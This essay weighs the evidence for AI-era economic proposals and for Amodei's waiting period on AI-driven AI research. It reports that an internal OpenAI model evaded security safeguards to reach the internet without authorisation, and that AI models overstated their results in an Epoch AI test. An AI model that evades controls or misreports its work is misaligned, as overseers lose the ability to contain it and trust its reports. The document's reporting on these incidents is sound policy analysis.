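These tests determine whether a source is included, but they don't measure how strong its evidence is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its own evidence as uneven. It rates the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities.

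### A written case instead of a score

Mukundan and colleagues argue against averaging the results for each link, because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another. If a proposal scored 9 out of 10 on five links and 1 on the sixth, its average would still be 7.7, even though one of the claims it depends on was probably false.

One proposal is for assessors to write a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that matters. It was designed for AI systems that make claims about people. The main example is an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they'll leave within a year. Its managers also read a low score from the model as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is therefore claiming that the model can predict who will leave, that leavers lack diligence, and that rejecting them improves recruitment.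 Its data support only the first claim, and only for the kind of people it hired in the past.

The assessor then responds to each claim separately. The employer must withdraw the claim about diligence because nothing supports it. The employer can't reject anyone automatically until it has evidence about all applicants and about the policy's effects. It could use the prediction more narrowly if it can justify that use.

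Mukundan and colleagues don't suggest applying this to policy proposals, but the reasoning carries over well, because a proposal's best-supported claim also tends to make the rest seem credible. However, written cases take longer than scores and are harder to compare. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether different assessors would reach consistent conclusions.

### Job training, link by link

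Retraining is the most popular policy for dealing with job losses from AI, according to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, and researchers have studied it unusually well. The most promising form is sectoral training, in which a provider screens applicants, trains them for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill, and helps them get hired.

The evidence about the problem is unsettled. In an updated payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues, the relative fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations has grown from 13% to 19%, according to the education and employment newsletter Work Shift. The researchers still couldn't establish that AI was the cause, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. For a training programme, the number of people who lose their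 jobs matters much more than the cause, as the rest of the chain shows.

The evidence that sectoral training can work is strong. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. In the three where training took a year or less, people who were offered a place earned 14%, 29% and 39% more in the second year than people who weren't. These figures include people who dropped out, and the comparison group was free to train elsewhere. Three of the evaluations followed people for at least five years, and gains of 12% to 34% remained at the latest check.

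The 39% comes from Year Up, which gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and a six-month internship. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in Year Up's 2013–2014 trial at $9,627 a year.

But Year Up is among the best programmes, so advocates who cite it as proof that "training works" are choosing a favourable example. One of the providers that Katz and colleagues reviewed had little effect on earnings. MDRC, which evaluated that provider, concludes in *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* that not all sectoral programmes raise earnings or employment. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 randomised US studies of job training in general. On average, offering someone a place raised their earnings by about $1,000 a year and cost about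 $13,000. Sectoral programmes did several times better, but attempts to copy them often failed.

The results also vary by year and city. Chetty and colleagues used tax records covering 327 million adults to predict what each participant would have earned without the training. They checked the predictions against 37 randomised trials and found a typical error of about $2,100, no larger than that of the trials. They then estimated Year Up's effect in years and cities where nobody had run a trial. The gain rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those in 2017. In one city it more than tripled between 2007 and 2022, while in another it stayed at around $6,800.

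This is a good reason not to apply GRADE's starting levels mechanically. For a city whose true effect is one standard deviation above average, the national trial result would typically be off by about $7,000, while an observational estimate for that city would be off by about $2,100. Chetty leads an organisation that invests in training programmes using these methods, but the comparison with 37 trials is a demanding check, and other researchers ran the trials.

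### What changes if AI displaces people quickly

All of this evidence comes from fairly small programmes in labour markets where employers were hiring. Several of the support factors would be missing if AI displaced people much faster or more widely.

The people the proposal would cover differ from those in the trials, which included only applicants who had passed a screening, most of them with low incomes and no degree. A laid-off accountant or programmer has lost a higher salary. Roodman and Massenkoff warn, according to Work Shift, that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to get back to their old incomes.

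Two studies of the main US public employment programme, set up under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, cover more relevant people but reach different conclusions. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analysed 23 million records and found that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees with similar people who got only help with their job search. For workers from jobs highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mostly because they moved into less exposed occupations. The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because few people in the 2026 study received formal retraining, and it measured how routine a job was, not how exposed it was to AI. Neither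 study assigned people to training at random, so the trainees may have been more motivated than the people they were compared with.

The vacancies might not be there either. According to Katz and colleagues, sectoral programmes raise earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs, and much less by getting more people into work. In Year Up, Chetty and colleagues found an average earnings gain of $10,163 where at least 80% of participants got full-time jobs in the target industry soon after finishing, and $3,040 where fewer than 31% did. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a hiring freeze might shrink the gains from training.

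Year Up mainly prepares people for office jobs in IT and in business and financial operations, which AI could affect a great deal. The programme has held up so far, with people who enrolled in 2022 earning $9,077 more two years later, when chatbots were already common. Chetty and colleagues also note that 90% of participants changed jobs within five years and still earned $5,762 a year more than they otherwise would have, so they think the gains may survive changes in technology. That seems too optimistic if AI shrinks a whole occupation, because finding work would then be much harder than changing employers while an industry is hiring.

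Trainees may also take jobs from other people. Chetty and colleagues assume, as is normal in such studies, that training one person doesn't affect anyone else's earnings. That's reasonable for 300 trainees in a large city but not for 300,000. If a trainee gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone in the comparison group, the trainee's gain and the other person's loss both widen the measured gap between the groups, although the number of people in work hasn't changed.

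Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested whether helping some job seekers takes jobs from others, in an experiment in France published in 2013. The experiment covered 235 areas and varied the share of young job seekers who received help finding work from area to area. Those who got help found stable jobs faster, but partly by taking jobs from those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. Training may displace fewer people than this kind of job-search help, because it can fill a shortage of workers such as nurses.

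A site that opened in a hurry would also probably do worse than the published results, because providers can take years to build relationships with employers, and Year Up needed a decade to double its effect. Outside the trials, Chetty and colleagues' records from three leading providers cover about 84,000 participants between 2007 and 2023, or roughly 5,000 a year, and a million displaced workers would be 200 times that annual number.

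Year Up costs about $28,290 per person, according to Social Programs That Work, which reviews trials of social programmes. Participants' extra earnings of $9,627 a year cover this in about three years, and the same source reports that they were still earning $8,251 more in the seventh year. The average programme in Roodman and Massenkoff's review would need 13 years to cover its cost. So if AI made the new skills worthless after five years, Year Up would still cover its cost but the average programme wouldn't. Employers currently pay $16,700 of Year Up's cost in return for interns. If they no longer wanted interns, other funders would have to pay the full $28,290 instead of about $11,600.

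The trials compare sectoral training with whatever services people would have found anyway, not with giving them the money, subsidising their wages or helping them stay in their old jobs. The American aid programme for workers displaced by foreign trade is one alternative, but Equitable Growth (2026) found that it failed to reach many of the people it was meant for.

On GRADE's scale, with each claim kept separate, a rough assessment might look like this:

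| Claim about sectoral training | Gradual expansion in a normal labour market | Rapid expansion during mass displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **It has raised earnings somewhere** | High | High |
| **It would do so here** | Moderate for an experienced provider, low for a new one | Very low |
| **Benefits exceed costs** | Moderate | Very low |
| **It beats the alternatives** | Low | Very low |

These ratings are judgements, and another assessor might move some of them by a level. But the top row, which advocates usually quote, is the same in both columns. The evidence supports expanding the best programmes steadily and measuring the results, but not relying on them to solve mass unemployment. Roodman and Massenkoff largely agree. They write that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate", but want governments to start testing and expanding the best programmes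 now.

### Rights, values and things nobody has measured

Grading evidence tends to favour whatever is easy to measure, as critics often object. Job training has dozens of randomised trials because a researcher can offer places by lottery and then look up people's earnings. A national limit on AI development would get a poor rating however good an idea it was. A "very low" rating means that nobody knows whether the remedy works, not that it fails. Someone who picked the proposal with the best ratings would often be picking the one that was easiest to study.

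The choice of outcome can mislead in the same way. Chetty and colleagues count wages that employers report to the tax authorities, but not self-employment income. Their data also can't show whether people like their new work or had to move away from their families to get it.

Some proposals don't rest mainly on outcomes. Many people believe that someone an algorithm has turned down for a job is owed an explanation and a chance to appeal, whether or not appeals improve hiring on average. No trial could refute that belief. Mukundan and colleagues hold that strong evidence for a system can't override separate legal constraints on its use. They also point out that a real statistical pattern can still be an unacceptable reason to deny someone an opportunity, for example because it reflects past disadvantage. GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework includes values and fairness, but a panel still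 has to decide how much weight to give them.

A proposal based on rights usually includes factual claims too. A right to appeal is supposed to let people correct wrong decisions. Researchers can check whether people know about it, whether they can afford to use it and whether the reviewer can overturn the decision. Mukundan and colleagues warn that an appeals process that only well-resourced applicants can use would add another barrier to fair treatment. Someone who proposes such a right should argue for it on moral grounds and provide evidence that the procedure would deliver it. Opponents of a rule should be equally open about their values. If they would object to a tax on AI whatever it did to employment, asking for more studies of employment only delays the argument over values.

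## How much evidence stands behind the labs' own proposals?

The chain of claims used to assess job training can also be used to assess the labs' own proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an economic programme in 2026, and at the end of November Dario Amodei outlined a law that would slow the use of AI to build better AI. Each proposal combines measures that governments have used for decades with others that nobody has tried.

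### A public wealth fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* contains 20 ideas, including a national investment fund that would let all citizens "share directly in AI-driven economic growth". That wording comes from OpenAI's own summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, which gives each idea a single sentence and cites no studies. The summary doesn't say who would pay into the fund, though Fortune (2026) reported that the full paper suggests some new sources of tax, including capital gains at the top, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns".

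The best real-world evidence comes from Alaska. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compares employment in Alaska with employment in a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same path before the payments began. The dividend didn't reduce the share of people in work, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that some people may have worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others.

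There is good evidence that a public fund can pay everyone for decades without reducing employment. It's much less clear that the US could copy Alaska's fund. Alaska owned the oil, but the federal government would have to acquire stakes in AI companies through taxes or purchases. Alaska's fund held over $80 billion in 2025 for about 740,000 people, or roughly $108,000 each. Matching that for 340 million Americans would take about $37 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. A smaller fund is possible, but it would pay smaller dividends or need decades to grow.

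A fund that held shares in AI companies would pay out most if AI did very well, which is also when the most people might have lost their jobs. This is a sensible theoretical argument for such a fund, but evidence from Alaska can't test it.

The problem the fund is meant to solve is also still mostly a forecast. OpenAI expects AI to move income from workers to owners. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay up to 2024, and the American findings about young workers concern hiring, not who receives the profits.

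### A four-day week

OpenAI also wants workers to share in productivity gains through better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. According to The Decoder, the paper recommends pilots of a four-day week with no loss of pay. A pilot needs much less evidence than a law does, because it tests whether the idea works.

The largest study of existing four-day-week pilots is *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (2025), by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues. They followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries through six-month trials, and compared them with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. Burnout fell in the trial companies, while job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved. People whose hours fell most tended to improve most, the kind of pattern that leads GRADE assessors to raise their rating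 of an observational study.

But the employers had volunteered, and presumably the ones that expected a shorter week to fail stayed away. The workers rated their own well-being and had an obvious reason to want the trial to succeed. The study also didn't measure the companies' output, which an employer would most want to know. To produce as much in four days as in five, people have to get 25% more done per day.

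The companies prepared by reorganising work, for example by cutting unnecessary meetings. That may work in an office, but a hospital that needs a nurse on the ward every day would have to hire more nurses. The trials are decent evidence that shorter hours are good for workers in willing companies. But they didn't test OpenAI's premise that gains from AI would pay for the extra day off, so they are weak evidence about what AI could make affordable for everyone else.

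### Exploratory ideas or marketing?

Some critics didn't take the paper seriously as policy. The essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* treated it as lobbying material and joked that the PDF was made for glossy printing so lobbyists could leave it on legislators' desks. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Altman told Axios the paper was a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

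The critics may be right about the motive, but that doesn't show whether a wealth fund would work. "Exploratory" seems a fair description of the evidence for OpenAI's ideas, since the company offered grants for further research on them when it published them. The label also means a company can get credit for suggesting higher taxes on itself without committing to support any particular tax.

### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

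When Anthropic sorted policies by scenario in October 2025, it didn't say how a government would know which scenario it was in. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Economic Policy Framework*, which uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger:

- **About 5%, with people changing jobs faster than usual:** investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, training grants and better job matching.
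- **About 10%:** automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, help for workers in the hardest-hit industries, and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job.
- **Above historical peaks:** income support that lasts for years and moves towards a common minimum, public investment in work such as care and teaching, and possibly new taxes and a universal basic income.

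The US is nowhere near the higher levels. Fortune (2026) reported in July that unemployment was 4.2% in June and that Anthropic's chief economist saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market.

The framework cites far more research than OpenAI's summary, including some that counts against its own proposals. One of these is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic cites American evidence that the scheme gets people back to work and pays for itself, because the government saves on benefits and collects more income tax. But it adds that studies from Canada and Germany are "less encouraging".

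The disagreement between the two studies of wage insurance matters because the discouraging one is a randomised trial, although it is also much older. The American study, by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compared workers displaced by foreign trade who were just above and just below 50, the age at which they became eligible. The Canadian project assigned displaced workers at random and found little effect on how quickly they returned to work. A government that wanted wage insurance for 25-year-old programmers would have to extrapolate from both.

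The evidence is strongest for unemployment insurance. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic, which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Most jobs eventually came back after those recessions. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, longer benefits would still help people pay the rent, but might only delay the point at which they need another source of income. Anthropic itself warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by tying income more closely to employment.

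The investment accounts have the least support, although Anthropic gives them the most space at the first level. None of the framework's 30 footnotes supports them. A randomised trial in Oklahoma gave newborns accounts with $1,000 in 2007, but it studied saving for college, not job loss. Anthropic says the accounts won't cushion job losses in the near term and have to start early because they grow slowly. At a 5% real return, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years, which wouldn't cover a month's rent in many cities. Anthropic wants larger contributions, including shares in AI companies, but doesn't say how large.

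### Is unemployment the right trigger?

A fixed trigger is an improvement on the 2025 list, but Anthropic's own forecasts suggest the highest trigger might not go off when it should.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September, models possible American economies in 2030. In the modest scenario, people use AI for 4% of tasks and the economy is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the most extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15.4% a year, but unemployment reaches only 11.9%, which is below the 14.8% of April 2020 and less than half of the peak in the Great Depression. A government that followed the headline unemployment rate would therefore still be at the second level even in this scenario.

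Actual unemployment could be higher because the model leaves out what happens when people who lose their income stop spending, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. It also leaves out policy responses. The framework recommends that governments watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

Income support makes sense whatever caused the job losses, but the cause matters much more for Anthropic's second-level proposal to support rules that make firms displace workers more slowly. If unemployment reached 10% because of a banking crisis, those rules would hold back AI without dealing with the cause. Yet the cause may be hard to establish. Anthropic notes in its labour-market study that the pandemic's effects were so sudden that they needed little statistical analysis, and that AI's may be less obvious.

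The case for slowing displacement also rests mostly on economic theory. Anthropic cites a paper by Anton Korinek, now one of its economists, and Joseph Stiglitz. They argue that governments should steer a technology when it causes large disruption and the tools for compensating people are imperfect. The argument is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how much slowing displacement would help or what it would cost.

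Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the highest level. It names candidates and promises to fund research on them, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### What cash payments do to work

A basic income is one of those candidates, and a good American trial has tested something close to it. The research organisation OpenResearch ran the trial, which Sam Altman helped fund. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), which Anthropic's footnotes don't cite.

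The researchers recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. They randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave the other 2,000 people $50 a month. Recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to be in work than the comparison group, and worked about 1.3 hours less per week. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower, a drop equal to roughly an eighth of the payments. They spent more time on leisure, and the researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of their jobs.

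This should reassure people who fear that free money would make everyone quit, but disappoint those who hope it would help workers hold out for better jobs.

The trial can't show what a national programme would do. Recipients knew the payments would end after three years, and they might make bigger changes if the money were permanent. They were also too few to affect local prices or wages, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the payments. Paying $12,000 a year to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion, close to half of all federal spending.

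Alaska's dividend fills some of these gaps because it is permanent and goes to a whole state, but the payments are much smaller. No study has tested payments that are large, permanent and universal at once, and none has tested them in an economy that lacks jobs. In such an economy, a fall in working hours might hardly matter, because other people would be glad to take those hours.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

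The third proposal is about controlling the technology itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

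The speed limit is the most novel part. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better ones, which then build still better ones. Amodei accepts that companies already do some of this, but he wants to prevent the full version, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon.

His remedy is a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company couldn't use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control.

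Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that this is much shorter than what Amodei recommends for everyone.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The plan assumes that AI is speeding up its own development, and there is now decent evidence that it is. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration* on 18 November that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

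Epoch AI (2026), a research group, got a much less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

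These findings are fairly consistent, because OpenAI counted finished tasks while Epoch AI tested for an original idea. Most research time goes to ordinary work such as fixing code and watching experiments. Suppose agents did 46% of a team's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The team would finish about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54), even if the agents never had an original idea. The real gain would be smaller if people had to check the agents' work or redo the failures. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and probably kept some they expected the agents to fail.

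More direct evidence comes from METR, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

The evidence for acceleration is good, but the evidence that full self-improvement is close is much weaker. Epoch AI's test is the more relevant of the two to full self-improvement, because a model that builds its successor without people would need to invent new methods. But the test is only one task, and it is most informative about models that had already been overtaken.

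Whether acceleration leads to a loss of control is a separate question. In at least one worrying incident, an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, after which the company delayed training its most powerful models in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This shows that a model can evade a particular company's controls, but not how likely a disaster is or how much acceleration raises the odds.

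### Why 60 to 90 days?

Amodei's "perhaps" suggests that he judged the length rather than calculated it. Others have picked quite different numbers. Nearly three weeks earlier, annawang (2026) had suggested starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The same post mentions an idea from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, that companies should do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

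A number of days could be justified by how long it takes to find a dangerous flaw. annawang argues that some problems are hard to find in short tests, such as those that appear only when many copies of a model work together or when one copy works on a task for a long time. If evaluators knew that such problems usually took 40 days to surface, 60 days would be sensible and 14 wouldn't. Nobody seems to have published how long they take. Participants in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues had up to eight weeks in the laboratory, so a trial like that would leave almost no time within 60 days to recruit people or analyse the results.

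If only "significantly" better models have to wait, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a long series of small improvements. To address this, annawang's design compares each version with the last model to complete its wait. The developer would also send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so that it couldn't quietly swap in another version.

### How much time would the wait buy?

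In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 10% faster, 60 days of work with the old one would have taken about 54.5 days with the new one, so the wait delays the company by five or six days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait delays it by 30 days. The control rod is therefore a fairly good comparison, since the wait has little effect when progress is steady and more when each model is a large improvement.

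Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls some of the assumptions generous, because they apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. The two analyses aren't independent, because Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project and both rely on that group's model. If that model is wrong about how AI research speeds up, both analyses will be wrong.

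Gould and Bostock cite Amodei's September argument that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and they estimate that a 60-day wait would provide between a sixth and a third of that. The wait is only one part of Amodei's plan, and an agency could lengthen it, but on current estimates it falls well short of his target.

Critics who want a much longer slowdown see little point in the 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Lifland sees some value in practising the technique but thinks that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

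### Would the extra time make AI safer?

Extra time reduces risk only if companies use it well. Amodei has one piece of evidence on this, and it comes from a different kind of delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He says the delay freed more staff for security work, and that they repaired more than 18,000 issues in the company's own systems.

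That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since eighteen thousand outdated software packages might matter less than one stolen password. Anthropic could perhaps also have moved the staff without a delay. Still, the example suggests that what a company does during a delay may matter more than how long it lasts. By Lifland's estimate, the six weeks put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so nearly all the benefit must have come from the security work.

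A waiting period doesn't require any such work, so a company could obey the rule without changing anything its safety team does. The case for a waiting period would be stronger if the law specified what evaluators had to do in the 60 days and what result would extend the wait.

There are also no good estimates of how much a wait would delay useful products and medical research, or of how much ground a company could lose to its rivals by waiting alone. Lifland would put more weight than Amodei does on an alternative, capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Nobody has tested the two approaches against each other outside a model.

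### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also includes safety advocates' longstanding reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them until few safeguards remain.

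The reply is a good reason not to exempt a model just because it is small. It doesn't address the point about costs, and arguably makes that problem worse, because covering more small models means more small companies have to pay for compliance.

The plan itself contains a better answer. The waiting period covers only frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it wouldn't apply to a startup that adapts a small model for an insurance company. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and says that following the rules shouldn't protect companies from being sued. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would more likely ask for the opposite on both points.

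None of this proves that Anthropic's motives are pure. Strict rules could still protect the leading labs from a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause, days after confidentially filing to go public, sceptics saw it as a possible business strategy. A rule can still be effective if the company proposing it is self-interested. Sacks's claim is also empirical, but he gave no figures for what the plan would cost a small company.

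In September, Sacks proposed relying on product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This would cost careful startups less, but it also relies on the untested assumption that fear of lawsuits would stop companies from taking risks whose damage they could never pay for. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

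### The claims side by side

The table rates the main proposals on each link in the chain. "Supported" means good studies or records back the claim, "partly" means the evidence is mixed, indirect or based on modelling, and "assumed" means there is little beyond argument. Longer unemployment benefits and a basic income would start only once unemployment was high, so their first claim does not need to be established in advance.

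| Proposal | The problem exists | AI causes it | It has worked somewhere | It would work here, at scale | Benefits exceed costs | It beats the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public wealth fund (OpenAI)** | Assumed | Assumed | Supported | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| **Four-day week (OpenAI)** | Assumed | Assumed | Partly | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| **Investment accounts (Anthropic)** | Partly | Partly | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
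| **Wage insurance (Anthropic)** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Assumed | Partly | Assumed |
| **Longer unemployment benefits (Anthropic)** | Set by trigger | Not needed | Supported | Partly | Partly | Assumed |
| **Basic income (a candidate for Anthropic)** | Set by trigger | Assumed | Partly | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| **Wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei)** | Partly | Supported | Assumed | Partly | Assumed | Assumed |

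## Do companies that ask for evidence supply it, or use the demand to delay?

Labs and investors often lack evidence for their own proposals, but this doesn't prove that they ask for it in bad faith, since nobody has good evidence about untried policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, makes the more serious charge that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. It also argues that a government that insists on strong evidence before it regulates may never get that evidence.

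They don't accuse everyone who calls for evidence of this. They describe those people as a diverse group who often disagree, and warn against judging them by quotes taken out of context. Their main worry is that the evidence has predictable gaps, so a policymaker who relies only on what researchers have already found will keep overlooking the same kinds of risk.

### Where the gaps are

Companies largely decide what outsiders learn about their products. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI system for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. The threats did no damage, but other developers could have learned from the mistake. Companies have a legal reason to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's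 email about a possible design fault can help the other side in court.

Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to, but the subtler associations that remain after such training are harder to find. Tests meant to measure safety may actually measure something else. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly tracked a model's general capability.

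Harms without a precedent are even harder to show evidence for. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster, which made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch killed its crew in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 5% of the time (0.72^9).

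*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) reports that a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities found that 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those in ethics, had at some point taken funding from big technology companies or worked for them. These figures don't measure influence, because a professor who won a small award from Google ten years ago counts the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on Google.

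Research on tobacco comes closer to measuring influence. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* describes a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Of the studies without financial conflicts of interest, 95.1% found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those the tobacco industry funded. The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may exist because companies chose to fund different questions. Casper and colleagues offer no such comparison for AI.

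They also don't discuss biases in the other direction. A researcher usually gets more attention for showing that a model can do something frightening than for showing that it can't, and some foundations fund AI research because they are worried about AI. So it isn't obvious that the published evidence as a whole understates the danger. The point about disclosure is stronger, because if only the company has the data, nobody else can correct a bias in either direction.

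### What tobacco and oil companies did

The tobacco industry is the best-documented example of delay. In 1954, the year the American Cancer Society reported a much higher death rate among smokers, the largest US cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced their chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The companies funded research that stirred up controversy, and they publicized the views of scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. In March 1956 British manufacturers likewise told the public that the evidence was conflicting and very incomplete.

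The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 document, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. Decades later, tobacco companies facing lawsuits from smokers argued instead that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, the Stanford historian Robert Proctor said in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

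The industry also tried to raise the standard of evidence. When studies found that second-hand smoke was harmful, its "Sound Science" campaign called for rejecting any evidence that didn't show at least a doubling of the risk, according to *The Science for Profit Model*. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20% and of heart disease by about 30%, so this rule would have excluded the evidence for both. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 people not exposed to second-hand smoke develop heart disease. A 30% increase means that 130 in every 1,000 exposed people develop it, which is a lot of extra illness across a country.

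The rule treats the size of an effect as a measure of its certainty, but enough good studies can firmly establish a 30% increase. Casado's definition of marginal risk, which counts only a new class of risk, has a similar weakness, though that doesn't mean Casado chose it for the reason the tobacco companies chose theirs.

From the mid-1990s, governments adopted reforms, known in Europe as Better Regulation, meant to make policymaking more transparent and evidence-based. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) notes that in some places British American Tobacco and other companies with harmful products had pressed for these reforms because they expected the new procedures to make health rules harder to pass.

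This is probably the closest precedent for a16z's proposal that every state AI law come with a statement of its burdens and benefits. It is a reason to examine the proposal's details but not to reject the idea, because a procedure that slows bad laws may be worth having even if some supporters hope it will slow good ones too.

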